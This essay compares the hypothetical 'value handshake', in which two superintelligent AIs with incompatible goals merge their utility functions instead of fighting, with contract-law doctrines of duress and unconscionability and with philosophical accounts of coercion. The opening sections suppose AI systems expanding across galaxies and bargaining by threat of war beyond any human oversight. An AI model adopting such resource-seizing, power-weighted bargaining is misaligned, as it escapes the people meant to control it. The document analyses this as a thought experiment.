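# Duress and Unconscionability as Tests of Bargains Between Unequal Powers

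## What a value handshake is and what contract law would ask of it

Duress and unconscionability are two grounds on which a court can refuse to enforce a contract. Judges in common-law countries (England, the United States and others whose law descends from England's) normally hold people to their bargains without reviewing whether the terms are fair. Duress applies when a party agreed because of an improper threat that left no reasonable alternative. Unconscionability applies when someone made a grossly one-sided bargain from a weak position. Both doctrines recognise that a person can sincerely agree to a bargain and still have a good complaint about it.

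Writers on advanced AI have described an extreme case of this, a hypothetical bargain called a value handshake. Two AI systems with incompatible goals, each strong enough to hurt the other, agree to merge instead of fighting. The merged system pursues a mixture of both goals, weighted toward whichever side would probably have won. The weaker system agrees because the alternative is a war it expects to lose, and a lawyer would want to know more about that war.

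### Paperclips and thumbtacks

The best-known version comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, published on April Fools' Day 2018. Its opening lines, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) reproduces alongside an audio version, present the essay as speculation allowed for the occasion. In the essay, humans build an AI whose only aim is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that aims to make thumbtacks. The two AIs expand until they meet.

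They could fight, but Alexander lists the drawbacks: the loser disappears, both sides pour resources into weapons, the winner may end up too weak to hold off a third party, and a superintelligence might wreck everything as it loses. Both are very good at prediction, so they may already know how the war would go. A treaty splitting the universe would avoid the fighting, but Alexander thinks they can do better. Suppose both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning. Together they could design a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix, then rewrite themselves into it. If some matter suits paperclips and other matter suits thumbtacks, one system can put each to its best use without negotiating across a border. It also faces any third party as a single power.

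The idea is a decade older than the essay. In *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list on advanced AI, Wei Dai (2008) considered two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, and keep paying for bargaining and enforcement indefinitely, or they can merge, and pay agency costs (the expense of getting managers to act for the owners). Dai argued that two AIs could merge without agency costs by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their goals, checking its design once while building it, and handing over everything they own. Dai thought that any society of AIs might "voluntarily merge" into one in this way.

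People have since applied the idea to states. In the comments on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), one commenter proposed that the United States and China build a joint superintelligence in which each has some influence, and another replied that this was "essentially a values handshake".

### The merged goal

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action whose outcomes have the highest average number, counting each outcome in proportion to its probability. If the paperclip AI has utility function U1 and the thumbtack AI has U2, the successor's function is

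U = w·U1 + (1−w)·U2

where w is a number between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the first party gets its way entirely, and at w = 0 the second does. In Alexander's story w is 0.6. Weights that follow each side's strength in this way are power weights.

The formula has two problems. The first is that utility numbers have no natural unit. Multiplying every value of U1 by ten leaves the paperclip AI's behavior unchanged, but U1 then counts ten times as much relative to U2 in the sum, so w means nothing until the parties fix a common scale. Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), an essay on bargaining between rival value systems, sets one by scoring total defeat as 0 and total victory as 100 for each side.

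The second trap is that a weight of 0.6 need not produce a 60-40 split. Let x be the share of resources that goes to paperclips. If each party values resources by their logarithm, so that returns diminish, the successor maximises 0.6·ln(x) + 0.4·ln(1−x), which is highest at exactly x = 0.6. But if each party values the last paperclip or thumbtack as much as the first, the successor maximises 0.6x + 0.4(1−x), or 0.4 + 0.2x, which is highest at x = 1. The successor then makes only paperclips, and the thumbtack AI would have been better off fighting.

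For goals that conflict this completely, participants in the online discussions of AI merging have proposed a lottery. The parties bargain over a probability distribution on the weights, draw once, and build the successor with the weights drawn. In the simplest case, the thumbtack AI gets a 40% chance of a successor that cares only about thumbtacks, which equals its chance of winning the war, and no war is fought. A lottery also works for all-or-nothing goals, such as when each AI succeeds only if 60% of the universe becomes its favourite object. An even split would then satisfy neither AI, and no division could satisfy both.

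### Why power sets the weights

Each side can compare merging with fighting. On Tomasik's scale, a faction with a 60% chance of winning expects 60 from war, leaving out the costs of war, so it will reject any compromise worth less than 60. Its rival will reject anything below 40. Tomasik concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". A paperclip maximiser twice as strong as a staple maximiser, for example, gets two thirds of the resources. Tomasik grants that this offends common intuitions about fairness and democracy, but sees no way around it.

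Tomasik points to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon made the underlying argument about states. Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, since both know in advance that fighting is costly and would be better off reaching the same result without it. Suppose states A and B are dividing something of size 1. A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If x is A's share under a peaceful deal, A prefers the deal whenever x is above p − c_A, and B prefers it whenever x is below p + c_B. Because both costs are positive, there is always a gap between those two numbers, and every settlement inside it is better than war for both sides.

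In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

In this model, if war would cost each of Alexander's AIs a tenth of the universe, the paperclip AI will accept any share above 50%, and the thumbtack AI will concede any share below 70%. Every split in that range beats war for both sides, so that requirement alone does not single out 60-40. When the costs are equal, 60-40 is the midpoint of the range. When they are unequal, the midpoint moves to p + (c_B − c_A)/2. If war would cost the paperclip AI 5% and the thumbtack AI 25%, the midpoint is 70%, though the odds of victory have not changed. A party can gain by making war more painful for the other side, which is why the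 disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if the talks fail, matters so much.

Fearon's argument needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, neither party can be risk-seeking, and the stakes must be divisible. If they aren't, the parties must find a substitute for dividing them, and he mentions Mafia bosses who allocated construction contracts by lottery. Tomasik describes an agent that breaks the second assumption because it thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size. This agent values half the universe for certain at a quarter of the maximum and a coin toss for all of it at half, so it prefers the toss. He suspects such agents are rare.

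Ordinary risk aversion pushes strongly the other way. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, works through a case in which the United States and China each stand to control 10,000 units of resources if they win and 1 unit if they lose, and both value resources logarithmically. At even odds, each would value the gamble the same as a certain 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. The equal split remains acceptable to both until one side's chance of winning passes about 92%.

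This limits Tomasik's claim. Strength does set a floor under what each party will accept, and I would not expect the parties to agree to any proposal that ignores it. But when both sides dislike risk, the floors can be very low, and a side with a 90% chance of victory could rationally accept half. Something other than strength then has to determine the point between the floors. Tomasik himself suggests that if staples can be made with paperclips inside them, the staple maximiser can offer to do that in return for more than its third. Alexander suggests that strong AIs might give weak ones extra weight, as a policy that would have served them well had they been the weak ones. A commentator in Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a set of notes on Alexander's essay, doubts that this is so simple, since it is unclear which imagined starting position the strong party should reason from.

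Fearon also explains why real states fail to reach these bargains. They have private information about their strength and reasons to bluff about it, and they often cannot commit to keeping a deal. The value handshake scenario assumes that neither problem arises, because the AIs agree on the odds and neither of them remains to break the deal once the successor exists.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

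A fixed w is right only if the two parties share the same beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves this for two parties who jointly build a machine and know each other's beliefs. The machine's policy is Pareto optimal if there is no other policy that both parties would judge better. To follow such a policy, the machine must evaluate each party's interests using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the machine has since observed, so the party that predicts better gains influence.

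In Critch's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27. Halving the cake gives each 20, and no fixed weighting of their interests gets both of them to 27.

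If Alice starts with a weight of 0.6 and Bob with 0.4, and the robot sees red, her weight becomes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and his becomes 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, a ratio of about 93 to 7. Bob welcomed the arrangement when he made it, so the share a party ends up with in a merger is poor evidence of whether the bargain was bad.

Critch also says that Pareto optimality is a weak standard. A machine that serves the first party and ignores the second satisfies it, since any change that helped the second would make the first worse off. Choosing between efficient bargains requires a further test, and courts have long been developing such tests in contract law.

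### What courts do with bad bargains

Contract law starts from freedom of contract, meaning that people may deal with whom they like on the terms they like, and courts will enforce the result. Each side has to give something in exchange, but the two things need not be of equal value. In *Batsakis v. Demotsis* (1949), a woman had borrowed drachmas in wartime Greece and promised to repay 2,000 US dollars. She said the drachmas had been worth about 25 dollars, but a Texas appeals court held her to the full 2,000, plus interest.

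Courts don't usually reprice contracts because judges are bad at pricing things, the parties usually know what a deal is worth to them, and nobody could rely on a contract that a court might reprice later. By this standard, power weights are unremarkable, and a strong party that gets 60%, or 95%, has negotiated a good price.

Courts consider the balance of power between parties mainly through duress and unconscionability. They also cancel contracts for fraud and certain mistakes, but those defences concern what a party knew. To prove duress, a frightened or desperate party must meet a list of requirements.

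A successful defence can make an agreement void or voidable. A void agreement never binds anyone, as when a man seizes a woman's hand and forces it to trace a signature. A voidable agreement binds until the wronged party chooses to cancel it, and this is the usual result when she signs because of a threat. If she goes on performing the agreement long after the threat has passed, she can lose the right to cancel. If she sold goods under the agreement and the other side has resold them to an innocent buyer, that buyer generally keeps them.

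AI systems such as the paperclip and thumbtack AIs cannot legally be parties to a contract. Contract law is still a useful comparison, because the case for the value handshake rests on both sides preferring it to a fight, and both sides of a highway robbery can also prefer a handover to a fight. The traveller would rather lose his purse than be shot. In Fearon's model, if p is close to 1 and the traveller would lose far more than his purse by resisting, the settlements that both sides prefer to violence include handing over the whole purse. Courts have never thought that this preference makes the traveller's promise binding. To explain why, they have had to work out which threats are improper and what the victim's situation should be compared with. Anyone who calls a power-weighted merger a fair bargain has to answer the same questions.

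The most obvious problem with the analogy is that there is no judge. Fearon notes that no agency above states can credibly threaten to punish them for using force, and Forethought makes the same point about any deal between great powers to share the future. Two superintelligences from different galaxies would be in the same position or a worse one. Any rule against coerced mergers would have to be one that the parties follow on their own when they bargain.

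The two AIs also have no agreed set of rights. The highwayman's threat is improper because the purse belongs to the traveller and shooting people is a crime. It is much harder to say who owns the unclaimed matter between two galaxies, or whether either AI owes the other a duty not to attack. Without some answer, "merge on my terms or I will destroy you" threatens more harm than "merge on my terms or I will stop trading with you", but a court could not use the AIs' rights to decide which threat is improper.

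The parties also cease to exist when they perform the contract. A voidable agreement lets the wronged party choose whether to cancel it, but after a value handshake only the successor remains to make that choice, and it already wants 60% paperclips.

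## What courts require before they call a bargain duress

American judges usually take their definition of duress from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement isn't legislation, but courts rely on it heavily. Section 174 covers duress by physical force, section 175 covers duress by threat, and section 176 explains which threats are improper.

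Section 174 covers cases where someone physically forces another person's hand to sign, which creates no contract. Such cases are rare. LibreTexts' *Duress and Undue Influence*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains this rule but mistakenly states that a threat of bodily harm also makes a contract void. A person who signs at gunpoint has still decided to sign, so section 175 applies and the contract is voidable.

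Under section 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the victim has to show that an improper threat induced them to agree and left them no reasonable alternative. A court can find duress even when the terms are fair, and unfair terms alone are not enough to prove it.

### Improper threats

Section 176 contains two lists of threats. Those on the first list are improper whatever the terms of the resulting deal: threats to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as assault or damage to property), threats of criminal prosecution, threats to bring a civil lawsuit in bad faith, and threats that breach the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the victim.

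LibreTexts gives the example of a buyer, Jack, who pays a dealer called Olson $2,150 for a used car that turns out to be a lemon. If Jack threatens to smash Olson's showroom windows unless Olson takes the car back at the same price, Olson can cancel the repurchase, even though a refund is a fair outcome. Olson can also cancel if Jack knows he has been tampering with odometers and threatens to have him prosecuted. Olson may be guilty, and Jack has every right to go to the police, but Jack would be using that right for private gain. Jack may threaten to sue for the purchase price, because anyone may ask a court for what they think is theirs, but he may not threaten to sue over invented losses.

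Whether a threat to break a contract is improper depends more on the circumstances. If Olson has promised free repairs and refuses to replace a dead transmission unless Jack agrees to buy his next car from Olson too, the threat is probably improper. If the part unexpectedly costs three times what Olson had budgeted, and he refuses to continue unless Jack pays for it, he may be acting reasonably.

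Section 176's second list covers three kinds of threat, which are improper only if the resulting exchange is also on unfair terms. The first is a threat of an act that would harm the victim without significantly benefiting the person making the threat. The Restatement's example is an employer who threatens to stop a former employee from finding work elsewhere unless he drops a legal claim. The second is a threat that earlier unfair dealing has made much more effective. For example, a seller lets a regular customer believe that the goods will arrive at the usual price, waits until it is too late to buy elsewhere, and then demands far more. This does not include a seller who merely discovers that a customer is desperate and has not misled him. The third is any other use of power for illegitimate ends, such as a water company's refusal to connect a developer unless he pays much more than similar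 customers do.

The acts on the second list can be legal. Philosophers and economists have their own theories of why a threat is suspect when carrying it out would not benefit the person who made it, but the Restatement simply treats such a threat as a reason to examine the terms. A judge who would normally refuse to ask whether a price is fair must therefore ask here.

### From life and limb to money

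Judges once found duress only when a threat concerned the victim's life, limb or liberty and was bad enough to frighten a man of ordinary firmness.

In the older cases on threats to property, a victim who paid on the spot could recover the money, but one who only promised to pay was, strangely, bound by the promise. In *Astley v Reynolds* (1731), a man paid a pawnbroker extortionate interest to get back his silver, and the court let him recover the excess. In *Skeate v Beale* (1841), a landlord seized a tenant's goods over unpaid rent, and the tenant promised to pay if the landlord released them. When he paid only a small part, the court held him to his promise, reasoning that fear for one's goods doesn't take away the free will of a person of ordinary firmness.

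Under a related rule, a threat couldn't be duress if the law offered compensation for the injury. Williston, in *Effect Of Adequate Legal Remedy*, part of a leading American treatise on contracts, rejected that rule as artificial so far as it forced people to suffer an injury merely because they could sue afterwards. Modern courts have also stopped asking whether a threat would have overcome a man of ordinary firmness, and instead ask whether it overcame this particular victim, however timid.

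English courts were late to accept economic pressure as a form of duress. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), Lord Burrows, one of the five judges, traces the doctrine to two trial-level rulings in the 1970s. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted it in 1982 in *The Universe Sentinel*, where a trade union had kept a tanker in port until its owners paid money, some of it into the union's welfare fund. The most common example of economic duress is a threat to break a contract unless the other side pays more.

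Judges also changed how they explained the doctrine. They used to say that duress overpowered the victim's will, which critics found unconvincing. *Stepping Out of the Morass of Duress Cases* (Kostritsky, 1989) cites the law professor John Dalzell, who pointed out in 1942 that the worse the alternative, the more genuine the consent. The traveller facing a highwayman really does want to hand over his purse. In *The Universe Sentinel*, Lord Diplock said instead that the victim consents, but because of pressure that the law does not regard as legitimate. On this view, duress depends mainly on whether the pressure was legitimate and much less on the victim's state of mind.

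### Causation and alternatives

The victim's state of mind still matters in deciding whether a threat induced the agreement. In *Barton v Armstrong*, an Australian case reported in 1976, a company director signed a deed buying out a former chairman who had threatened to have him murdered. The director also had sound business reasons for the buyout. The Privy Council in London heard the final appeal and held that the threats needed to be only one of his reasons for signing, and that the chairman had to prove they had made no difference. Victims of economic pressure get less help. In *Huyton v Cremer* (1999), an English judge refused relief because the pressure had not been a significant enough cause of the agreement.

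The standard American example of a victim with no reasonable alternative is the New York Court of Appeals' *Austin Instrument, Inc. v Loral Corporation* (1971). In July 1965 the US Navy gave Loral a $6 million contract for radar sets, with damages payable for late delivery and a right to cancel if Loral defaulted. Loral needed about 40 kinds of precision gear part and ordered 23 of them from Austin. In May 1966 Loral won a second Navy contract, and Austin bid to supply all 40 parts. When Loral offered to buy only the parts on which Austin was the lowest bidder, Austin threatened to stop deliveries under the first order unless Loral paid higher prices on that order, including for parts already delivered, and bought all 40 parts for the second contract from Austin. It stopped deliveries soon afterwards.

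Loral contacted the ten gear makers on its list of approved suppliers. The best any of them offered was to begin deliveries in October, but Loral needed parts for sets due in September. It wrote to Austin that it had "no choice or alternative" and accepted its terms. After the last delivery, in July 1967, Loral asked for its money back. Austin sued for about $17,750 still owing on the second order, and Loral sued for $22,250, the total of the price increases on the first.

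Loral lost in two courts and won in the third by four votes to three. Chief Judge Fuld held that a threat to break a contract is wrongful but does not by itself establish duress. The victim must also show that it could not get the goods elsewhere and that suing for breach would not have been an adequate remedy. Loral met both requirements. A lawsuit would eventually have brought compensation, but in the meantime Loral would have had no gears, and it risked owing damages to the Navy and losing future government business. Fuld also thought it unreasonable to expect a maker of military radar to try suppliers it didn't know.

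The three dissenters thought the trial court had already settled this as a question of fact. A trade registry listed many other gear makers, and Loral had called only those it usually dealt with. The judges disagreed about how hard a victim must look for alternatives before a court will find that it had none, and Fuld's answer was fairly generous to the victim.

Loral made no claim on the second order. Austin was free to refuse that order unless it got all 40 parts, but it already owed Loral the 23 parts in the first order. New York courts still make this distinction. Commercial Division Blog's *Court Rejects Economic Duress Claim* (2019) describes a ruling in which Justice Masley held that a party claiming economic duress must be entitled to the performance the other side is withholding.

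### Waiting too long

Austin also argued that Loral had lost its right to cancel by waiting a year. The court agreed that victims must act promptly, but excused Loral because Austin could have stopped deliveries again at any time until the last one. Loral made its demand three days after that delivery.

The buyers in *The Atlantic Baron*, one of the two English cases from the 1970s, waited longer. A Korean shipyard had agreed to build them a tanker for a fixed price in US dollars. When the dollar lost a tenth of its value in 1973, the yard demanded 10% more on the remaining instalments, without any legal ground. The buyers had already arranged a valuable charter for the ship, so they agreed to pay while reserving their rights. The yard delivered the tanker in November 1974. The buyers made the final payments without protest and did not ask for the extra money back until the end of July 1975.

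The judge, Mocatta J, held that the yard's threat to break the contract was economic duress, but the buyers still lost because they had affirmed the new price. They paid without complaint and then did nothing for eight months, although they could have protested safely once they had the ship. They had privately meant to reclaim the money all along, and had kept quiet partly because the same yard was building them a sister ship, but the judge held them to their outward conduct. A Canadian court reached a similar result in *Stott v Merit Investment Corporation* (1988). An employee who feared for his job had signed a promise to cover a client's debt, on the spot and without a lawyer. The court would have found duress if his later conduct had not amounted to approving the deal.

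The rule protects the stronger party, which needs to know whether it has a contract, but it is hard on a weaker party that still depends on the stronger one long after the deal. The time for challenging the deal starts to run when the pressure stops, and in a lasting relationship the parties can disagree about when that was.

### Pressure from someone other than the buyer

Paul and Alice Leffmann, German Jews from Cologne, had owned Picasso's *The Actor* since 1912. By 1937 they had lost their business, their home and most of their money to Nazi persecution, and they fled to Italy. Italy soon became dangerous too, and they needed cash to reach Switzerland. In June 1938 they accepted an offer they had recently turned down, selling the painting to Paris art dealers for $13,200, or $12,000 after commission. A New York gallery resold it in 1941 for $22,500, and the buyer gave it to the Metropolitan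 Museum of Art in 1952. In 2016 the Leffmanns' great-grandniece, Laurel Zuckerman, sued the museum, arguing that the couple had sold under duress.

The trial judge dismissed the case in 2018. She took the family's history as true, but held that under New York law the other party to the contract must have caused the duress. Neither the dealers nor the museum had threatened the Leffmanns. She added that the couple had spent nearly two years exploring a sale, had turned down offers, and had other assets. The point about other assets is weak because they had already sold the Italian properties she mentioned.

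If a third person threatens someone into a contract, the Restatement lets the victim cancel it unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and gave value or relied on the deal. But no official had threatened the Leffmanns in order to make them sell the painting. They sold it because the persecution had made them need money. An Italian expert told the court that Italian law also required a specific threat directly linked to the sale.

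An Italian decree of 1945 went further than the country's duress rule. It let people affected by the racial laws undo certain sales made at a loss without proving any threat from the buyer. It applied only to sales after 6 October 1938, so it did not cover the Leffmanns' sale about four months earlier.

On appeal, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Zuckerman v. The Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2019) but expressly did not decide the duress question. It held that the family had waited too long, since nobody had asked for the painting back between 1938 and 2010, although the couple had successfully pursued other claims for wartime losses. The duress ruling therefore has only a trial court's authority, but it follows the accepted principle that a buyer who profits from someone's desperation hasn't committed duress if other people caused that desperation.

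### Threatening something legal

In *Times Travel*, the pressure came entirely from the other party, and everything that party threatened was legal. Times Travel was a small family-owned agency in Birmingham that sold almost only tickets to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines (PIAC), then the only airline flying there directly from Britain. PIAC could end the arrangement with a month's notice. By 2012 many agents were demanding commission they said PIAC owed them, but Times Travel stayed out of the lawsuits under pressure from PIAC.

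On 14 September 2012 PIAC gave Times Travel notice that its agency contract would end in October. Three days later it cut the agency's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60, as the contract allowed. On 24 September it offered a new contract that restored the tickets but required the agency to give up any claim to past commission. A director of the agency had seen a draft some days earlier, but PIAC had not let him take a copy away to get legal advice. Times Travel signed because otherwise it would have gone out of business.

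In 2014 Times Travel sued for the commission. The trial judge held that it could cancel the waiver, but also found that PIAC had genuinely believed it did not owe the disputed sums. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because of that belief, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Times Travel as well. Neither side disputed that PIAC's threats had caused the agreement or that Times Travel had had no reasonable alternative. The only question was whether pressure by lawful means had been illegitimate.

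All five judges accepted that lawful-act duress exists. Blackmail is a crime even when the blackmailer threatens something legal, and English courts had already let people escape contracts because of lawful-act duress. Lord Hodge, writing for four of the judges, sorted the successful cases into two kinds.

In the first kind, someone uses knowledge of a crime by the victim or a close relative to get a private benefit. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son had forged his father's signature on notes for large sums, and the bank implied to the father that his son faced transportation for life unless the father took on the debt. The House of Lords released the father. Section 176 covers these cases in its entry on criminal prosecution.

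In the second, someone who faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position, and then makes him give up the claim. Lord Hodge found two examples. In *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), the liquidators of a collapsed company, Akai Holdings, needed shareholder approval for a scheme that would pay for their work. The former chairman, James Ting, controlled enough votes to block it. He refused to explain missing records, used his votes against the scheme, and relied on forgery and false evidence to defend those votes. With a court deadline close, the liquidators agreed to drop all claims against him if he withdrew his opposition. The Privy Council held that the settlement did not bind them.

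The other was *The Cenk K* (2012). A shipowner agreed to carry scrap metal to China, broke the contract by giving the ship to someone else, and then promised a substitute and full compensation. The customer relied on that promise and stopped looking for another ship. The substitute was going to be late, so the Chinese buyers demanded a price cut. The owner then offered a discount that fell well short of the loss, and refused to provide even the late ship unless the customer waived all its claims. The customer accepted under protest, and the court let it cancel the waiver.

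Lord Hodge concluded that pressure by lawful means is illegitimate only when it is reprehensible enough to make enforcing the contract unconscionable. PIAC's conduct did not meet that test. It had given notice, cut the allocation within its rights, and made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, without using forgery, false promises or other reprehensible means.

### Why a monopoly was not enough

Times Travel was in a hopeless position because PIAC was the only seller. But Lord Hodge said that English law has no doctrine of unequal bargaining power and no general duty to negotiate in good faith. A monopolist may refuse to deal, or charge a premium for dealing. If PIAC could have demanded cash for a new contract, he saw no reason why it should not demand the waiver of a claim.

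He drew on *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1994). Gallaher was the only English distributor of several popular cigarette brands. It delivered a load of cigarettes for its customer CTN to the wrong warehouse, and thieves stole them before Gallaher could move them. Gallaher wrongly but sincerely believed that CTN had to bear the loss, and threatened to stop giving CTN credit unless it paid for them. CTN paid £17,000 and could not get it back. The judges held that controlling monopolies was Parliament's job, that Gallaher could withhold credit for any reason or none, and that it had made its demand in good faith.

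Lord Burrows would have given the last point more weight. On his test, a lawful threat in support of a demand is illegitimate if the threatener deliberately created or increased the victim's vulnerability to the demand and made the demand in bad faith. Bad faith means that the threatener does not genuinely believe it is owed the money, or does not genuinely believe it has a defence to the claim it wants waived. PIAC met the first condition when it cut the ticket allocation, but not the second, because it believed it had a defence.

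The two tests therefore give different results when a company knows it owes money but, within its contractual rights, withholds business from its creditor until the creditor gives up the claim. Lord Burrows would call that duress. Lord Hodge would call it hard bargaining unless the company had also done something like what Ting did. Lord Hodge objected that parties usually settle commercial disputes on guesses about who would win, that bad faith would be hard to prove, and that Lord Burrows's rule would make settlements uncertain. The difficulty of proof seems the weakest of these objections, since judges regularly decide whether a person was honest. *CTN* shows a drawback of Lord Hodge's own position, because Gallaher kept the £17,000 even after it knew that it had no right to the money.

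Lawyers still disagree about the test. Garske (2026), in *The Test for Lawful but Illegitimate Pressure*, compares both approaches with a third, popular with Australian judges, which asks whether the threat is disproportionate to the threatener's legitimate interest in the demand. Garske prefers Lord Hodge's standard because neither bad faith nor disproportion accounts for how much the threatener's earlier conduct matters.

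Garske also counts a third kind of lawful-act duress, threats to the person, which the UK Supreme Court recognised in *Law Debenture v Ukraine* (2023). Ukraine had borrowed $3 billion from Russia in 2013 by issuing bonds. It later refused to repay, arguing that Russia had forced it to borrow by threatening its trade and territory. The court held that the trade pressure was not duress under English law, but that the alleged threats of force could be, whatever their status in international law, and that question had to go to trial. Whether the bargain was enforceable could therefore depend on which of Russia's threats had produced it.

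### Background inequality and the case for certainty

Critics have long complained that duress law focuses too narrowly on the moment of the threat. Kostritsky cites several of them, including writers in the critical legal studies movement, who argued that contract law hides the economic injustice behind bargains by presenting the parties as free and equal. Robert Hale, a lawyer and economist whom Kostritsky also cites, took the criticism further in 1943. A shop owner can withhold the shoes, the customer can withhold the money, and the state will use force to back either of them. Each agrees to the sale to avoid what the other threatens. If Hale is right, a bargain reflects how the law has distributed rights to refuse, and a test that condemns only threats beyond one's rights leaves that distribution unexamined. Under such a test, PIAC's threat to ruin Times Travel counted for little because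 PIAC had the right to carry it out.

The usual argument for keeping duress narrow is that commerce needs certainty. Almost every contract involves some pressure, and if a court could undo one because the stronger side had pushed hard, nobody could rely on a signed agreement or a settled dispute. Jack Beatson, a professor who later became a judge, conceded in 1991 that the English approach leaves much objectionable conduct unchecked, but he thought judges should not normally decide what is socially unacceptable, and Lord Hodge agreed.

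A test of unequal power would also be hard to apply, because the larger party doesn't always have more leverage. In *Dold v Murphy*, a 2020 decision of the New Zealand Court of Appeal, a buyer had made a valuable offer for all the shares in a company. Two shareholders with 93.8% between them wanted to accept. The third, with 6.2%, refused to sell unless he received much more than his proportionate share, and he got it. The court held that this was not duress, because he was free to keep his shares. To apply a rule against exploiting weakness, the court would first have had to decide which side was weak.

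Certainty is a less convincing defence of the majority's test in *Times Travel*, because "reprehensible" is imprecise. Singapore's highest court has refused to adopt unconscionability as a general test for duress and similar doctrines because it could find no workable criteria for it. Garske replies that judges already apply the same standard elsewhere and work out its meaning case by case, much as a cricket umpire can penalise unfair play without making the rules of cricket meaningless. That works for a court with many past cases to draw on, but the parties to a value handshake would have no such court.

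Judges in *CTN* and *Times Travel* could leave monopolies to competition law and consumer legislation, and Italy could pass a decree for sellers whom its duress rule did not protect. Two AI systems negotiating a merger would have no legislature to fill such gaps, so a duress rule would have to deal with unequal power by itself or leave it unchanged.

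## How philosophers tell a threat from an offer

Lord Diplock's explanation of duress, that the victim consents but under illegitimate pressure, helps only someone who can already tell which pressure is illegitimate. Judges have worked that out case by case, while philosophers have looked for a general rule. Most of these philosophers begin with the narrower question of what makes one proposal a threat and another an offer. Most also think that threats can coerce people and offers cannot, so in their view the answer determines which proposals can be coercive.

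### The victim who chooses sensibly

Dalzell objected to the theory that duress overpowers the victim's will. A highwayman's victim, he argued, really does want to hand over his purse, since he has compared losing it with losing his life and chosen sensibly. A theory of duress therefore has to explain why a promise he makes in that position doesn't bind him.

The observation is much older than Dalzell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that a person who acts from fear of violence still acts voluntarily. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes concluded from a similar view that a promise extorted by fear is valid, at least when the promiser needed to make it to save his life and no ruler has forbidden such promises.

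Perhaps duress is instead a feeling, some mixture of fear and reluctance. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, test that idea with two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. In both, someone called Uncool wants to get into the VIP area of a nightclub that is short of money. In Boycott, Uncool tells the owner to open the door or lose Uncool as a customer, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In Slander, Uncool threatens to spread false rumours, which would also cost the club $1,000. The owner gives in both times.

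The owner faces the same loss and feels the same pressure in both cases. Dougherty thinks the owner's consent is valid in Boycott, where Uncool proposes to stop going to his nightclub, but invalid in Slander, where Uncool proposes to spread lies about it. The difference is that people are allowed to stop going to a nightclub but not to spread lies about it. Kiener and Patterson think the law should likewise treat a contract as valid in Boycott and invalid in Slander.

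The philosopher Joel Feinberg nevertheless tried to build an account on the amount of pressure. He defined coercive pressure as the threatened harm minus the harm of complying, and coercive burden as the two harms added together. If losing a purse is 5 units of harm to a traveller and dying is 1,000, the pressure is 995 and the burden is 1,005. These figures can explain why the traveller gave in, but they can't be used to tell Boycott from Slander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other awkward results. A sufficiently tempting offer would count as coercion, and so would a threat to pat someone on the back if that person was terrified of it.

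### Nozick's two baselines

Most later work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In simplified form, P wants to stop Q from doing something, so P tells Q that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it. P has coerced Q if Q believes this and holds back partly to avoid the consequence. If Q does it anyway, P has only attempted coercion. Chaining Q to a wall doesn't count either, because Nozick was interested in how people influence each other's choices.

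These conditions do not yet separate threats from offers. A travel agent trying to sell a holiday tells a customer that if she keeps her money, she will get no holiday. That has the same form as a robber's warning that if she keeps her valuables, he will hurt her. Even "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company with a life-saving medicine.

Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing each proposal with a baseline of what normally happens. If the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. A robber who says he will hurt people unless they hand over their valuables makes a threat, because people who keep their valuables normally go unharmed. A travel agent who sells a holiday makes an offer, because people who pay nothing normally get no holiday.

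Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This could mean what will probably happen (the predicted baseline) or what ought to happen (the moral baseline). The two usually coincide, but they differ in Nozick's slave case. An owner beats his slave every day for no reason. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some unpleasant task. The proposal is an offer when judged against the predicted baseline, since refusing leaves the slave no worse off than usual, but a threat when judged against the moral baseline, because the owner ought not to beat him at all.

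Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, in which he is not beaten, so Nozick counts the proposal as a threat. The same rule selects the predicted baseline in another of his cases, which Zimmerman (1981) discusses in *Coercive Wage Offers*. A drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 announces that from now on the addict must also do him some disagreeable favour. Morally, the supplier ought to sell him nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick again finds a threat.

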